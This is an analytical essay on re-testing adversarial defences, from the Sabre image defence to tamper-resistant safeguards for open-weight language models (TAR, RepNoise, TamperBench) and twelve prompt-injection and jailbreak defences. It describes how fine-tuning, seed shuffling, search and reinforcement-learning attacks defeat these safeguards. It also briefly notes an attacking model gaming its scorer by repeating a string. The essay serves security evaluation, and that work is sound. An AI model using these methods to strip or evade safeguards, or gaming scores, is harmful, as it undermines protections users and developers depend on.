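Carlini traced the weak attack to the way Sabre's test code used BPDA, the 2018 audit's technique for getting past a step with no usable gradient. The code applied BPDA to Sabre's whole cleaning transformation, which already had a usable gradient, so the substitute gradient sent the attack in the wrong direction. When Carlini removed BPDA and changed nothing else, robust accuracy fell to 0%. A reader who noticed BPDA in the code might easily have taken it as a sign of a careful adaptive test.

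Diallo and Patras replied that their first code release had been incomplete and published a new version, which included a rounding step that their paper had not described. Rounding does lack a useful gradient, and this time the code did not use BPDA. When Carlini applied BPDA to that one line, robust accuracy fell "below baseline levels", he writes in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*.

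On MNIST, however, this second attack succeeded only 21% of the time, which may be because of the rounding line. The number of decimal places it keeps depends on eps, the usual name for the attacker's limit. When eps is 0.3, it keeps none, so each value becomes 0 or 1. A black pixel that the attacker has raised to 0.3 goes back to 0, and a white one lowered to 0.7 goes back to 1. Most pixels in a handwritten digit are close to black or white, so rounding would undo most of the attacker's changes.

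The rounding works much less well on colour photographs. At 8/255, the usual limit on an attacker's changes for CIFAR-10, the same formula rounds to one decimal place. A value of 0.53 normally rounds to 0.5, but an attacker can raise it to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6. The classifier's input therefore changes by 0.1, about three times as much as the attacker changed the original value. If the values in a photograph are spread evenly, about 63% of them are close enough to a rounding threshold for this to work. In reply to the second attack, Diallo and Patras said that their fix needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10.

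### Six weeks of requests

Carlini wanted to test this adjustment, but by his account the authors could not say where their paper described it, explain what it was, or supply the code. He e-mailed them six times in six weeks. He also asked the conference's programme chairs for help, but learned nothing new from several exchanges with them. On 6 May 2024, two weeks before the conference, he published the first two attacks.

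Carlini received the new code about three weeks later, after the conference. When Diallo presented Sabre on the conference's second day, Carlini had already broken both public versions, and nobody outside the team could examine the next one. The update changed about 300 lines, and the paper again didn't describe the changes. Carlini disabled one line while running the attack, and robust accuracy fell back to 0%. He wrote that he was tired of the saga and that there was nothing new to learn from this break.

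The authors then revised the defence a third time. Carlini's paper, in its version of 1 July, adds a fourth break.

Carlini also included the Sabre authors' response in his paper. They said they had left the additional details out of the original paper because conference papers have limited space and the details were not fundamental to the method. Carlini replied that if the details matter for robustness, the original paper should have described them, and if they don't, the defence fails with or without them.

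Carlini's argument is a sound criticism of the paper. Sabre takes up 19 pages of the proceedings, and a sentence or two would have been enough to describe a rounding step. But the argument leaves open whether the authors invented the step after the first attack or had used it all along and thought it too routine to mention. If they had used it all along, the published figures would have come from the complete system, and Carlini's first attack would have tested a version without the rounding. The account of the e-mails is also Carlini's own, whereas anyone can inspect the code changes.

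### What a frozen release would have settled

Public code made the first break quick and hard to dispute. Carlini ran the authors' own program with one line changed, whereas in 2017 he had to rebuild most of the detectors himself. The authors replied that they had released the wrong code, since they could not say that he had misunderstood it.

The changes Carlini printed show that Sabre's code was modified between his attacks. Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code, gives each version of a file a short label based on its contents. His first attack starts from a file labelled b8ae9f8 and his second from one labelled 319aebd. The code's history was available, but nothing in it identified the version that had produced the results in the paper.

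If Diallo and Patras had deposited an uneditable copy of the exact code, trained models and settings behind each figure when IEEE S&P accepted the paper, readers would have known which version "Sabre" meant. An artifact evaluation, in which a committee examines the materials behind an accepted paper, could have stored that copy. If the deposited code had no rounding step, the first attack would have refuted the published results, and everything after that would have concerned a new defence. If it did have the step, the second attack would have been the relevant test. Diallo and Patras could still have improved Sabre, but as a second version with its own figures.

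A frozen release would not have improved the original test. The frozen code would still have contained the misplaced BPDA, and anyone who ran it would have reproduced the 83% and the 94%. The claim at a limit of 0.5 could be rejected even without a frozen copy, because no later component can raise accuracy on identical grey pictures above chance.

The deposit would also have to record what information the defence was given during the test. Sabre's rounding depended on eps, and if the authors set eps to the attacker's limit, as the name suggests, the defence was adjusted to the size of the attack it would face. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports a related problem with a guardrail, a filter placed around a language model. With the same attack, prompts, defence and judge, the guardrail's benefit was statistically significant in three of four cases or in none, depending only on the text that filled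 one internal slot. A stronger attack would not have exposed this. The 2019 guidelines discuss at length what testers may hide from the attacker, but this problem concerns what they may reveal to the defence.

Code alone is sometimes not enough to run a defence properly, even when nobody is changing it. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), which tests whether AI systems can break published defences, thanks many of the defences' authors for help in implementing them correctly, and three people by name for help in reproducing their work. Re-testing therefore depends partly on the cooperation of people who may lose by it. With Sabre, that cooperation was slow, and the programme chairs did not speed it up.

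Attackers need to publish their code too. The multi-resolution defence's author found a coding error in the 2024 attack on it. The attack ran in stages, and *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) explains that after $k$ stages the changes could be as large as $k\cdot 8/255$. After eleven stages they could reach 88/255, about a third of the full brightness range.

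In November 2025, the entry for Diallo and Patras's Sabre paper in dblp, an index of computer-science publications, showed no correction or withdrawal. An index can miss a correction, so this is weak evidence about what the conference did. But someone who found the paper through that entry would not learn from it that the paper's central result had failed.

### The offer of a dinner

Carlini ended his blog post with a standing offer of dinner to anyone who breaks a defence against adversarial examples accepted at one of the four top security conferences (IEEE S&P, USENIX Security, CCS and NDSS) and sends him the attack before he publishes his own. He would buy the dinner at the next conference they both attend. He left out machine-learning conferences because they accept too many such defences. He also asked people not to rush, and said he would probably still buy the dinner if a good attack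 arrived somewhat after his.

The offer was partly a joke, but he was serious about the shortage. He estimated that hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, could break these defences, and was surprised that dozens weren't racing to do it. They would have had few new defences to test. According to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, IEEE S&P and USENIX Security together accepted only four papers on defences against this kind of attack in 2023, and 21 on attacks.

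The low academic reward probably explains much of the shortage. Carlini called his own first attack on Sabre "entirely uninteresting", and a conference that looks for new techniques would have little reason to accept a paper about it. He could post it anyway because he already had a reputation and a readership. A doctoral student who spent two months on the same correspondence might have only a deleted line of code to show for it, and might have annoyed two senior colleagues. Others may have broken Sabre privately and not written it up, so the dinner does not prove that nobody else was checking, but a private break would not have warned anyone who read the paper.

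Sabre was also easy to test, because it used small images, its code was public and an attack had already been written. Testing a defence for a language model is much harder. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 defences from leading machine-learning conferences that outsiders had broken with adaptive attacks, and doubts that outsiders will do the same for language models. The models are expensive to run and the attacks are inefficient, so many researchers "will lack the resources or incentive" to check other people's claims.

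## Tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight models

In 2024, researchers at Princeton and Google re-tested two defences for open-weight language models, which took more resources than re-testing Sabre. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, so they cannot monitor users or block requests, and a lasting safeguard has to be in the weights themselves. Ordinary safety training does not last, because a few steps of fine-tuning (further training on new examples) can stop a model from refusing harmful requests.

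Some researchers claim that developers can remove dangerous knowledge from a model before publishing it, and train the model so that later fine-tuning will not bring the knowledge back. If the claim is wrong, a developer who relies on it may publish a model they would otherwise have kept private, and nobody can recall the weights.

### Training against simulated tampering

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) proposed a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They assume that the attacker has the weights and can fine-tune them, but will spend far less than it would cost to train a new model.

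TAR starts with an ordinary safeguard. It trains the model to turn dangerous text into random noise in its internal layers, while keeping its abilities on harmless text. The second stage adapts adversarial training, in which a model practises against attacks, to changes in the weights:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on dangerous text for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
2. Measure at several points how much the copy has recovered.
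3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would recover less, while keeping its performance on harmless text.
4. Repeat 750 times, drawing the attacks from a small set.

If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $a(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack $a$, TAR looks for weights that minimise

$$\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_a\big[L_{\text{tamper}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda_2\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

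The first term is large when attacks succeed, and the second is large when the model does badly on harmless text. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much each term counts. When Tamirisa and colleagues raised $\lambda_1$ from 1 to 4 and left $\lambda_2$ at 1, the model's average score on dangerous biology after an attack fell from 39.9% to 35.2%, but its score on harmless questions also fell, from 62.5% to 54.7%.

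Calculating exactly how a change in $\theta$ affects the result of 64 training steps would take too much compute. TAR instead assumes that any change to the starting weights carries over unchanged to the weights after the attack. BPDA attacks on image purifiers use the same shortcut when they treat the purifier as a step that changes nothing.

The choice of $L_{\text{tamper}}$ mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximise the attacker's errors, the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of fine-tuning, but the attack then recovered. When they instead rewarded the model for keeping the attacked copy as uncertain as possible about the next word, the simulated attacks failed throughout.

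### What TAR's authors measured

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, using a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions called WMDP. The questions cover expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons without asking for anything directly hazardous. Guessing gives 25%, so a score near 25% suggests that the model lacks the knowledge. These results come from the paper's revised version of February 2025:

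| Subject | Undefended model | TAR before fine-tuning | TAR after fine-tuning (average) | Harmless questions, undefended and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

In biology, the score for the best of four other methods rose to 61.3% after fine-tuning. TAR did far better than these methods in its own paper's tests, but it lowered scores on harmless questions by 10.6 percentage points.

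A second version of TAR, meant to preserve refusals, was much less convincing. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded against it 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Before fine-tuning, they succeeded more often against this version of TAR (31.4%) than against the ordinary model (14.7%).

TAR's developers had tested their own defence fairly hard. They used 26 attacks on the biology version, most unlike those in training, and ran them for 500 steps instead of training's 64. When one attack broke an early version, they added a simulated form of it to the training, which lowered the model's score after that attack from 58.7% to 29.7%. They take this as proof that weaknesses can be patched, but it also means that part of TAR's success depended on training against the right kind of attack.

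### Repeating the same attack

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-tested TAR and an earlier defence, RepNoise, by Rosati and colleagues. They chose these two because both papers stated a clear threat model and described conditions under which the defence would fail. They attacked the defenders' published models using only fine-tuning, the one kind of attack the original threat models allow.

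Rosati and colleagues reported that a model defended with RepNoise still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code always presented the examples in the same order, so repeating the test gave the same result. Qi and colleagues changed only the order, running each attack five times and shuffling the examples with a different random seed each time. The published results fell within the range they observed. But at two of the three settings in the original test, the defended model became almost as harmful as the undefended one in the worst of the five runs.

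The same thing happened with TAR. Its original paper reported that two fine-tuning attacks failed completely and that a third raised the biology score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with TAR's own code, and each raised the score above 60% in its best run.

A single run can easily miss such a weakness. Suppose an attack restores the knowledge in 30% of the possible orders. One run then has a 70% chance of missing it, and five runs have a 17% chance of all missing it. An attacker can keep trying until one order works.

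The choice of random seed can also change which of two defences looks better. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compared two defences, RepNoise and BECON, on a scale where a lower score means less harm. With the first seed, RepNoise scored 15.74 and BECON scored 27.47. With two more seeds, RepNoise scored 44.35 and 36.91, while BECON scored 24.61 and 24.57. The ranking in the paper's main tables came from the first seed alone.

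### Code, questions and averages

Qi and colleagues repeated the tests with a widely used training program in place of the defenders' own code. Fine-tuning broke both defences more reliably, and RepNoise became about as vulnerable as the undefended model. They also found errors in the RepNoise code, including that 75.3% of the test examples were also in both the data used to train the defence and the data used to attack it. This overlap could help either the defence or the attack, but it makes the published score a poor measure of performance on new questions.

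The safeguard in an early version of TAR could be bypassed without fine-tuning the model. Its biology score rose from about 25% to over 45% when the questions were put in the model's normal chat format and people or another model read off the answers. A later version fixed this weakness but overreacted to harmless biology questions.

Further fine-tuning on harmless text also restored much of the knowledge that both defences had supposedly removed. A model cannot learn dangerous biology from such text, so the knowledge must still have been there. Tamirisa and colleagues, however, report that fine-tuning on economics texts raised TAR's biology score only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The findings are compatible because the texts and training settings differed, but the economics test alone could not show that the knowledge was gone.

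Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR works largely by making the first steps of fine-tuning unstable. Tamirisa and colleagues had seen a similar effect with their first loss and thought their new loss had solved the problem. If Qi and colleagues are right, TAR resembles gradient masking in image classifiers, because it obstructs the attacker's optimisation but leaves the underlying weakness in place.

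They also criticise TAR's original paper for averaging its results over 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same data with different settings. Two of the 28 used a lighter form of fine-tuning that largely broke the defence, as the paper itself had found. If 26 attacks left the score at 25% and two restored it to 70.5%, the average would be only about 28%, even though an attacker would use one of the two that worked.

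### What a narrower claim would say

In their re-evaluation, Qi and colleagues recommend that defenders either test everything their threat model allows or narrow the threat model to what they have tested. They give the example of burglar-resistant safes, where a TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover longer attacks or other tools, and buyers know this.

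A comparable claim for a language model would specify the kinds and length of fine-tuning it covers and the worst result over several seeds. Qi and colleagues add that defenders should use well-tested attack code, look for side effects and be careful with the word "unlearning". They accept that a weaker safeguard can still be useful, for instance if it stops people from removing a model's protections by accident. They also acknowledge that TAR and RepNoise may make attacks harder and that later versions may do better.

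### The reply from TAR's authors

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted the main findings and revised their paper in February 2025, two months after the re-evaluation appeared. They traced the chat-format weakness to the data meant to preserve TAR's harmless abilities, which contained a significant amount of the material they wanted to remove. They cleaned the data and trained new models.

They attribute the seed problem to a component of a popular software library, which had replaced the seeds they chose with a default one. As a result, the test attacks presented examples only in orders that TAR had already trained against, so the original test was easier than they knew. This also qualifies the advice to use popular code, since the mistake came from a popular library.

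After the correction, TAR's resistance to 1,000 steps of fine-tuning varied with the seed, as Qi and colleagues had found. Tamirisa and colleagues report that the resistance remained consistent for 500 steps against nearly all their attacks. They originally claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps, but in the revised paper they claim hundreds.

This is an improvement, and a much more useful reply than the changing versions of Sabre. However, the revised results are averages over three seeds and 26 attacks, so they still don't show the worst case. The abstract also states without qualification that attackers cannot remove the safeguard within hundreds of steps, but the body of the paper reports mixed results against the lighter form of fine-tuning.

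The 500-step limit also offers little protection if further steps are cheap. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that 10,000 steps on a relatively small model cost about $200. At that rate, another 500 steps would cost about $10.

### Thanks in both directions

The revised TAR paper thanks Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei, Nicholas Carlini, Prateek Mittal and Peter Henderson for useful discussions. All five are among the re-evaluation's ten authors. The re-evaluation thanks Rosati, who led the work on RepNoise, and three of TAR's authors. Both TAR and its re-evaluation appeared at ICLR 2025.

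The thanks in the TAR paper may be for the re-test, since they appear in the version that responds to it. They do not show that the re-testers helped to build TAR. Henderson had a closer connection to the subject, because in 2023 he and others proposed an earlier defence based on simulated tampering. The TAR paper criticised that defence's loss function and compared TAR with an adapted version of the defence. Henderson could have wanted the general approach to succeed or a competing defence to fail.

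The contact seems to have improved the test. Qi and colleagues checked with both teams that they had reproduced the defences correctly, and used the newer TAR model by default because the TAR team asked them to. They still published results that contradicted both papers. All the models discussed above are Llama models, and the Princeton authors ran all the Llama tests, so Carlini, then at Google, did not run those tests himself.

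The TAR paper had also tested RepNoise, a competing defense. In its refusal experiment, jailbreaks succeeded against RepNoise 74.5% of the time after fine-tuning, slightly more than against the ordinary model. The comparison is loose because the two models came from different generations of Llama, but the result agrees with what Qi and colleagues found.

### TamperBench

The re-evaluation covered two defences. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tried to give the whole field a common test, as AutoAttack and RobustBench had done for image classifiers. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues argue that published results are hard to compare because studies use different attacks, threat models and measures. They list four defences and three common safety tests, and no two of the defences had been evaluated on the same test. They also cite a review led by their co-author Stephen Casper.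 It found that defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, whereas in tests by other people the best defences resisted several hundred.

TamperBench subjects 21 open models, five of them with defences added by their original authors, to nine kinds of tampering. Eight are forms of fine-tuning, including two on harmless data, and the ninth alters the model's internal representations while it runs. For each pair of model and attack, a program tries 40 combinations of settings and keeps the most harmful result in which the model loses no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. This limit excludes attacks that make a model willing to answer but too damaged to be useful.

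Hossain and colleagues measure harm with StrongREJECT, a grader by Souly and colleagues that gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers. Each of the 21 models scored at least 0.74 on the 0-to-1 scale under at least one attack. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82, close to the strongest attack's 0.84, so breaking these models did not require a sophisticated attack. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as those with 8 billion.

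Of the five defended models, TAR had the clearest effect, lowering the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any attack, TAR scored only about 0.18 on the general knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Since StrongREJECT also grades the quality of harmful answers, TAR may have scored lower partly because it was a less capable model.

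However, TamperBench measures whether models refuse harmful requests, so it does not repeat the test of TAR's main claim. TAR's best results concerned dangerous knowledge, and the TAR paper had reported only a modest benefit for refusals.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models with about 8 billion parameters. On two of the models, four defences left the average harm score within 0.04 of the undefended score. Two other defences cut the Llama models' general knowledge scores from 0.38–0.46 to below 0.1, yet average harm stayed at 0.70 or more. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

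These tests used the settings recommended in the original papers, but a defender could object that different models need different settings. Hossain and colleagues therefore searched for better settings for two of the defences. Harm still reached at least 0.82 in every case against full-strength fine-tuning. Against a much weaker attack, the defence Booster reduced harm from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model and from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. A claim that a defence resists limited tampering may therefore be true for some models even when a broader claim is false.

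The testers had links to the defenders here too. Casper had helped develop one of the five defended models, which did no better than most of the others. The Center for AI Safety, where several of TAR's authors worked, supplied the computing power. FAR.AI, a research organisation that employed three of the testers, had hosted a talk on TAR by Mantas Mazeika in October 2024. These links do not appear to have made the results more favourable to the defences, and others can check the results using the public code.

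### Safeguards still without such a test

No defence in TamperBench withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) concludes that fine-tuning defences for open-weight models are vulnerable to simple attacks.

TamperBench left out safeguards that keep dangerous knowledge from entering a model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes one that filters such material out of the original training data. Qi and colleagues found that TAR and RepNoise left the knowledge in the model, so fine-tuning on harmless text could bring it back. Filtering avoids this weakness. A filtered model may still learn the missing material if someone supplies it, and tests by the model's makers cannot replace an independent one.

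A safeguard that passes every fine-tuning test may still fail against other kinds of tampering. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model on their own computers can manipulate its prompts or internal representations, which takes much less effort than fine-tuning and leaves the weights unchanged. Another framework, *TamperTest*, measures a model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after. Applied to TAR, it would have shown how long the protection lasted before it began to depend on the seed.

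## Twelve language-model defences re-tested in 2025

TAR and RepNoise had to withstand attackers who can alter a model's weights. Most defences for language models face a weaker attacker, who can only write text for the model to read. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had bypassed twelve such defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. In most of the original evaluations, the attack success rate had been close to zero.

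### Four types of defence

Three of the twelve defences add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks untrusted material so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. Another method repeats the user's request after that material, and RPO adds a passage automatically optimised to prevent jailbreaks.

Three other defences retrain the model. StruQ and MetaSecAlign teach it to ignore instructions in the material it is processing, and Circuit Breakers disrupts its internal computation when it starts to produce something harmful.

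Four of the twelve defences are filters: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. A filter is a separate program that checks the model's input or output for attacks.

The last two defences depend on something the attacker is assumed not to know. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret word and ignore the input, and accepts the input only if the model repeats the word. MELON runs the model twice, the second time with a harmless substitute for the user's request. If the model takes the same action both times, MELON attributes the action to planted text.

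Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the twelve defences on 80 scenarios in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where a model handles e-mail, travel and chat messages while an attacker plants text in what it reads. For the other four, they used only the field's existing tests for that kind of defence.

### Four families of attack

All the attacks repeat a cycle of proposing a text, scoring how well it worked, and using the best attempts to write new ones. They differ in who or what proposes the texts.

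Gradient attacks use the model's gradient to choose which words to swap, much as PGD uses it to change pixels, then substitute the nearest real word. Nasr and colleagues used them only against RPO.

In the reinforcement-learning attacks, a second language model writes the attacks. It sends a text, receives the answer and a score, and tries again, making five attempts per session. After 32 sessions on the same example, training adjusts the attacking model to produce texts more like those that scored best. These attacks targeted four defences: RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel.

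Search attacks evolve the attack text without changing the model that writes it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts eight at a time, and another model graded the results from 1 to 10. Each search could query the defended system up to 800 times.

The last family was people, more than 500 of them, competing for $20,000 in prizes.

Automated attackers can also exploit flaws in the evaluation. In the StruQ experiments, the attacking model could choose both the words the target had to produce and the text around them. It learned to repeat one string many times, because language models tend to echo repetition, and got high scores that did not measure StruQ's robustness. Nasr and colleagues report this themselves and advise people to read the successful attacks as well as the scores.

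### What the new attacks found

| Defence | Earlier result | Result in the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | as low as 1% | 99% on three of four models |
| Repeating the user's request | as low as 1% | 95–100% on three of four models |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| StruQ | under 2% for hand-written attacks | success in every case tried |
| Data Sentinel | almost no attacks missed | bypassed in every case |

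Circuit Breakers failed against every harmful request in its test, and RPO fell too.

StruQ's original evaluation reported more weakness than the table suggests. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) also tried two automated attacks, which succeeded 97% of the time against an undefended model. StruQ reduced the success rate of one to 9% but the other only to 58%, and they concluded that it was "not yet fully secure". Data Sentinel's original evaluation also included adaptive attacks, and the defence missed almost none of them. Its re-test therefore repeated the 2020 finding that an attack can be adaptive and still too weak.

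For the defences that work with any model, the re-testers ran both AgentDojo's standard attack, which is a fixed template, and their own search on the same scenarios. This is the cleanest comparison in the paper because only the attack changes.

| Defence | User's tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
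| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Repeating the request | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

PIGuard and MELON look perfect against the fixed attack. PIGuard kept some of its strength under the search, but Gemini completed only about half as many of the user's tasks with it as without it. Keeping MELON secret gave little protection. On another model, Llama 3.3, a search given no information about the defence succeeded 76% of the time, because it found by chance texts that worked in the real run but not in the second one. A search given full details of MELON succeeded 95% of the time.

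Nasr and colleagues write that the prompting defences offer no more robustness than having no defence. Their figures for Gemini support this, but those for GPT-5 Mini do not. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, a difference of about 22 scenarios out of 80, without reducing performance on the user's tasks. Each figure comes from a single run of a search whose results vary a lot, and the re-testers expect that a larger search budget would close the gap. It might, but until somebody runs that attack, their claim of no improvement is stronger than the table supports.

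### The human contest

Human contestants received a scenario, wrote a text to plant in it, and watched how the model reasoned and acted in response. Collectively, they beat every challenge without knowing which model they were attacking or whether a defence was present. A success earned 5,000 points minus the length of the text, so they kept shortening attacks that already worked.

Both people and the search program attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every one, while the program succeeded in 69% with its 800 queries. This comparison favours the humans because it counts hundreds of them as one attacker, while the program had one run with no restarts. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

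The contest is less informative about how much each defence helps. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it, and the success rate was also higher with Spotlighting than without. This doesn't show that the defences make attacks easier, because the figures are shares of submissions, and a contestant who has found a working attack may submit a dozen shorter versions of it. Contestants' skill also varied, and the contest tested each defence on only one pair of tasks. With MELON, the success rate on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 11.1% to 0.4%, which suggests that contestants had to work much harder before one of them succeeded.

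### Testers who had written defences

The re-test has fourteen authors. The USENIX Security 2026 programme lists six at Google or Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one, Carlini, at Anthropic. It lists the others at Northeastern University, ETH Zurich and two smaller companies.

One of the twelve defences, StruQ, has four authors, including Chawin Sitawarin, who also ran the re-test's search attacks. Milad Nasr, rather than Sitawarin, ran the reinforcement-learning attack that defeated StruQ, but Sitawarin co-wrote a paper stating that defences like his offer no meaningful security against adaptive attackers. Sander Schulhoff, who helped to organise the contest, wrote the web page that the re-test cites for the method of repeating the user's request. Google's researchers reported a 90% attack success rate against Google's own filter. People rarely have a motive to exaggerate the failure of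 their own or their employer's defences.

The list also shows how small the field is. David Wagner, who worked with Carlini on the audits of 2017 and 2018, is StruQ's fourth author and later worked on MetaSecAlign. One of the field's most experienced attackers therefore helped build two of the twelve broken defences.

The re-test's omissions deserve more suspicion. CaMeL, a defence from 2025, has the model plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so planted text cannot change the plan. Five of CaMeL's ten authors (Carlini, Hayes, Shumailov, Terzis and Tramèr) are among the fourteen testers. The testers excluded CaMeL and two similar systems because the attack would be bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, and they added that such systems suit only some tasks and make a model noticeably less useful. That is a fair reason, since running an attack that cannot work would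 have been pointless, and the re-test paper recommends building scenarios where the plan does depend on what the model reads. But the list of twelve failures omits the testers' own defence and the only kind of defence they expected to hold, so "twelve out of twelve" does not apply to all language-model defences.

Zhan and colleagues, none of whom took part in the larger re-test, had found much the same thing earlier. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), they tested eight published defences against prompt injection in 2025 and got past each one more than half the time.

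### Budgets, costs and comparisons

The search could make 800 tries, with a grade after each, and could read the confidence score of the filter that caught it. Someone who plants text in a web page usually can't even see what the model did with it. This difference is some reason to discount the filters' results, but less reason to discount the paper as a whole, because most searches against Gemini needed few tries. The median successful search took 13 queries with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 21 with PromptGuard, which an attacker with an ordinary account on the same service could manage in an afternoon.

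PIGuard raised the median to 46, and MELON raised it from 58 to 110 on GPT-5 Mini. These medians exclude scenarios where the search failed, so they understate the extra work for the attacker. Slowing an attacker down mattered little with image classifiers, where an attack that needed ten times as much computing still took only seconds. It may matter more with a service that can suspend an account after fifty suspicious messages.

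Measured robustness depends on the attacker's budget. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), where AI agents devise the attacks, the most robust model resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the largest budget.

Nasr and colleagues report how many queries the attacks used but not how much money they cost. Training an attacking model over many rounds of 32 sessions costs far more than a search that ends after 13 queries, and a bank deciding whether to rely on a filter would want to know which of the two is needed to break it. Other researchers can't repeat the reinforcement-learning attack exactly, because it started from an unreleased model without safety training. If the defence is public, they can still check the outcome by running the attack's texts against it.

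The results also cannot be used to rank the twelve defences. Success against StruQ meant getting the model to produce certain words, while success against Data Sentinel meant redirecting the model to a different task, which it then performed with over 80% accuracy. The attack success rates of 100% for Circuit Breakers and 71% for PIGuard come from different attacks, models and measures, so they do not show that PIGuard is the better defence.

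### Why text is harder to test than images

Carlini and Tramèr, two of the re-testers, had already argued that such tests would be difficult. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, which they co-wrote with Rando and Zhang, first came out in 2025 and appeared in revised form at ICML 2026. It claims that the move from image classifiers to language models has made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate.

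With images, researchers limit how much an attacker can change a picture so that its true class stays the same. Jailbreaks don't need this limit, because the model should never give certain answers whatever the user writes. Researchers therefore allow any input, but then cannot agree on which attacks count. For example, if a user supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but the user learns nothing new.

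There is no agreed measure of harm either. Rando and colleagues point out that an ineffective defence can get a nearly perfect score from one of the usual automatic judges if its filter resembles that judge, because both miss the same harmful answers.

The automated attacks are also weak. With images, an optimiser finds the worst case better than any human, but optimisers for text do little better than random search, and people still find attacks that programs miss. The contest results are consistent with this, although a single person did only modestly better than the program.

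Many authors lack a strong automatic attack, so they test against a fixed set of known ones. A defence can learn to stop those attacks without learning anything general, and the filters in the re-test had been trained on collections of known attacks. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li show how little a fixed test may measure. They let a language model attack others over several rounds in 21 scenarios. When they counted only the attacker's first message, sent before it had seen any reply, the success rate was 0–1%.

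Finally, companies update their models without announcing it, so a result from March may concern a system that no longer exists in June.

The complaint about defining harm applies mainly to the jailbreak defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers. Eight of the twelve defences were tested on AgentDojo, where a program checks whether the model carried out the planted task, so no judge has to decide what is harmful. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear.

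### The case for progress

Rando and colleagues set out four opposing views and answer them. One is that the field looks worse because it now deals with real attackers instead of a toy problem. They partly agree, and recommend that papers state whether they demonstrate a real danger or study a well-defined problem to understand it.

Another argument is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images. An image classifier must never mistake a cat for guacamole but must still recognise real guacamole, whereas a chatbot only has to withhold certain content from everyone. Rando and colleagues reply that a forbidden answer can take endless forms, and that a user can piece it together from the answers to a series of innocent questions.

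Companies might also settle for layers of imperfect safeguards that make failure rare. One objection is that outsiders can no longer properly test systems this complicated and secret, so the approach sacrifices understanding for a safety gain that may not be real.

The remaining view, that newer models are harder to attack than older ones, has the best evidence, some of it from the re-test. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded 35% of the time against undefended Llama 3.3 and never against GPT-5 Mini. The search succeeded 100% of the time against Llama 3.3 and 75% against GPT-5 Mini. Rando and colleagues respond that models have improved in the average case but barely in the worst case. The drop to 75% matters little if a single success does the damage, but the drop from 35% to zero matters a great deal to a company worried about thousands of casual attackers who copy a known trick. Nasr and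 colleagues similarly consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, even though a determined one gets through.

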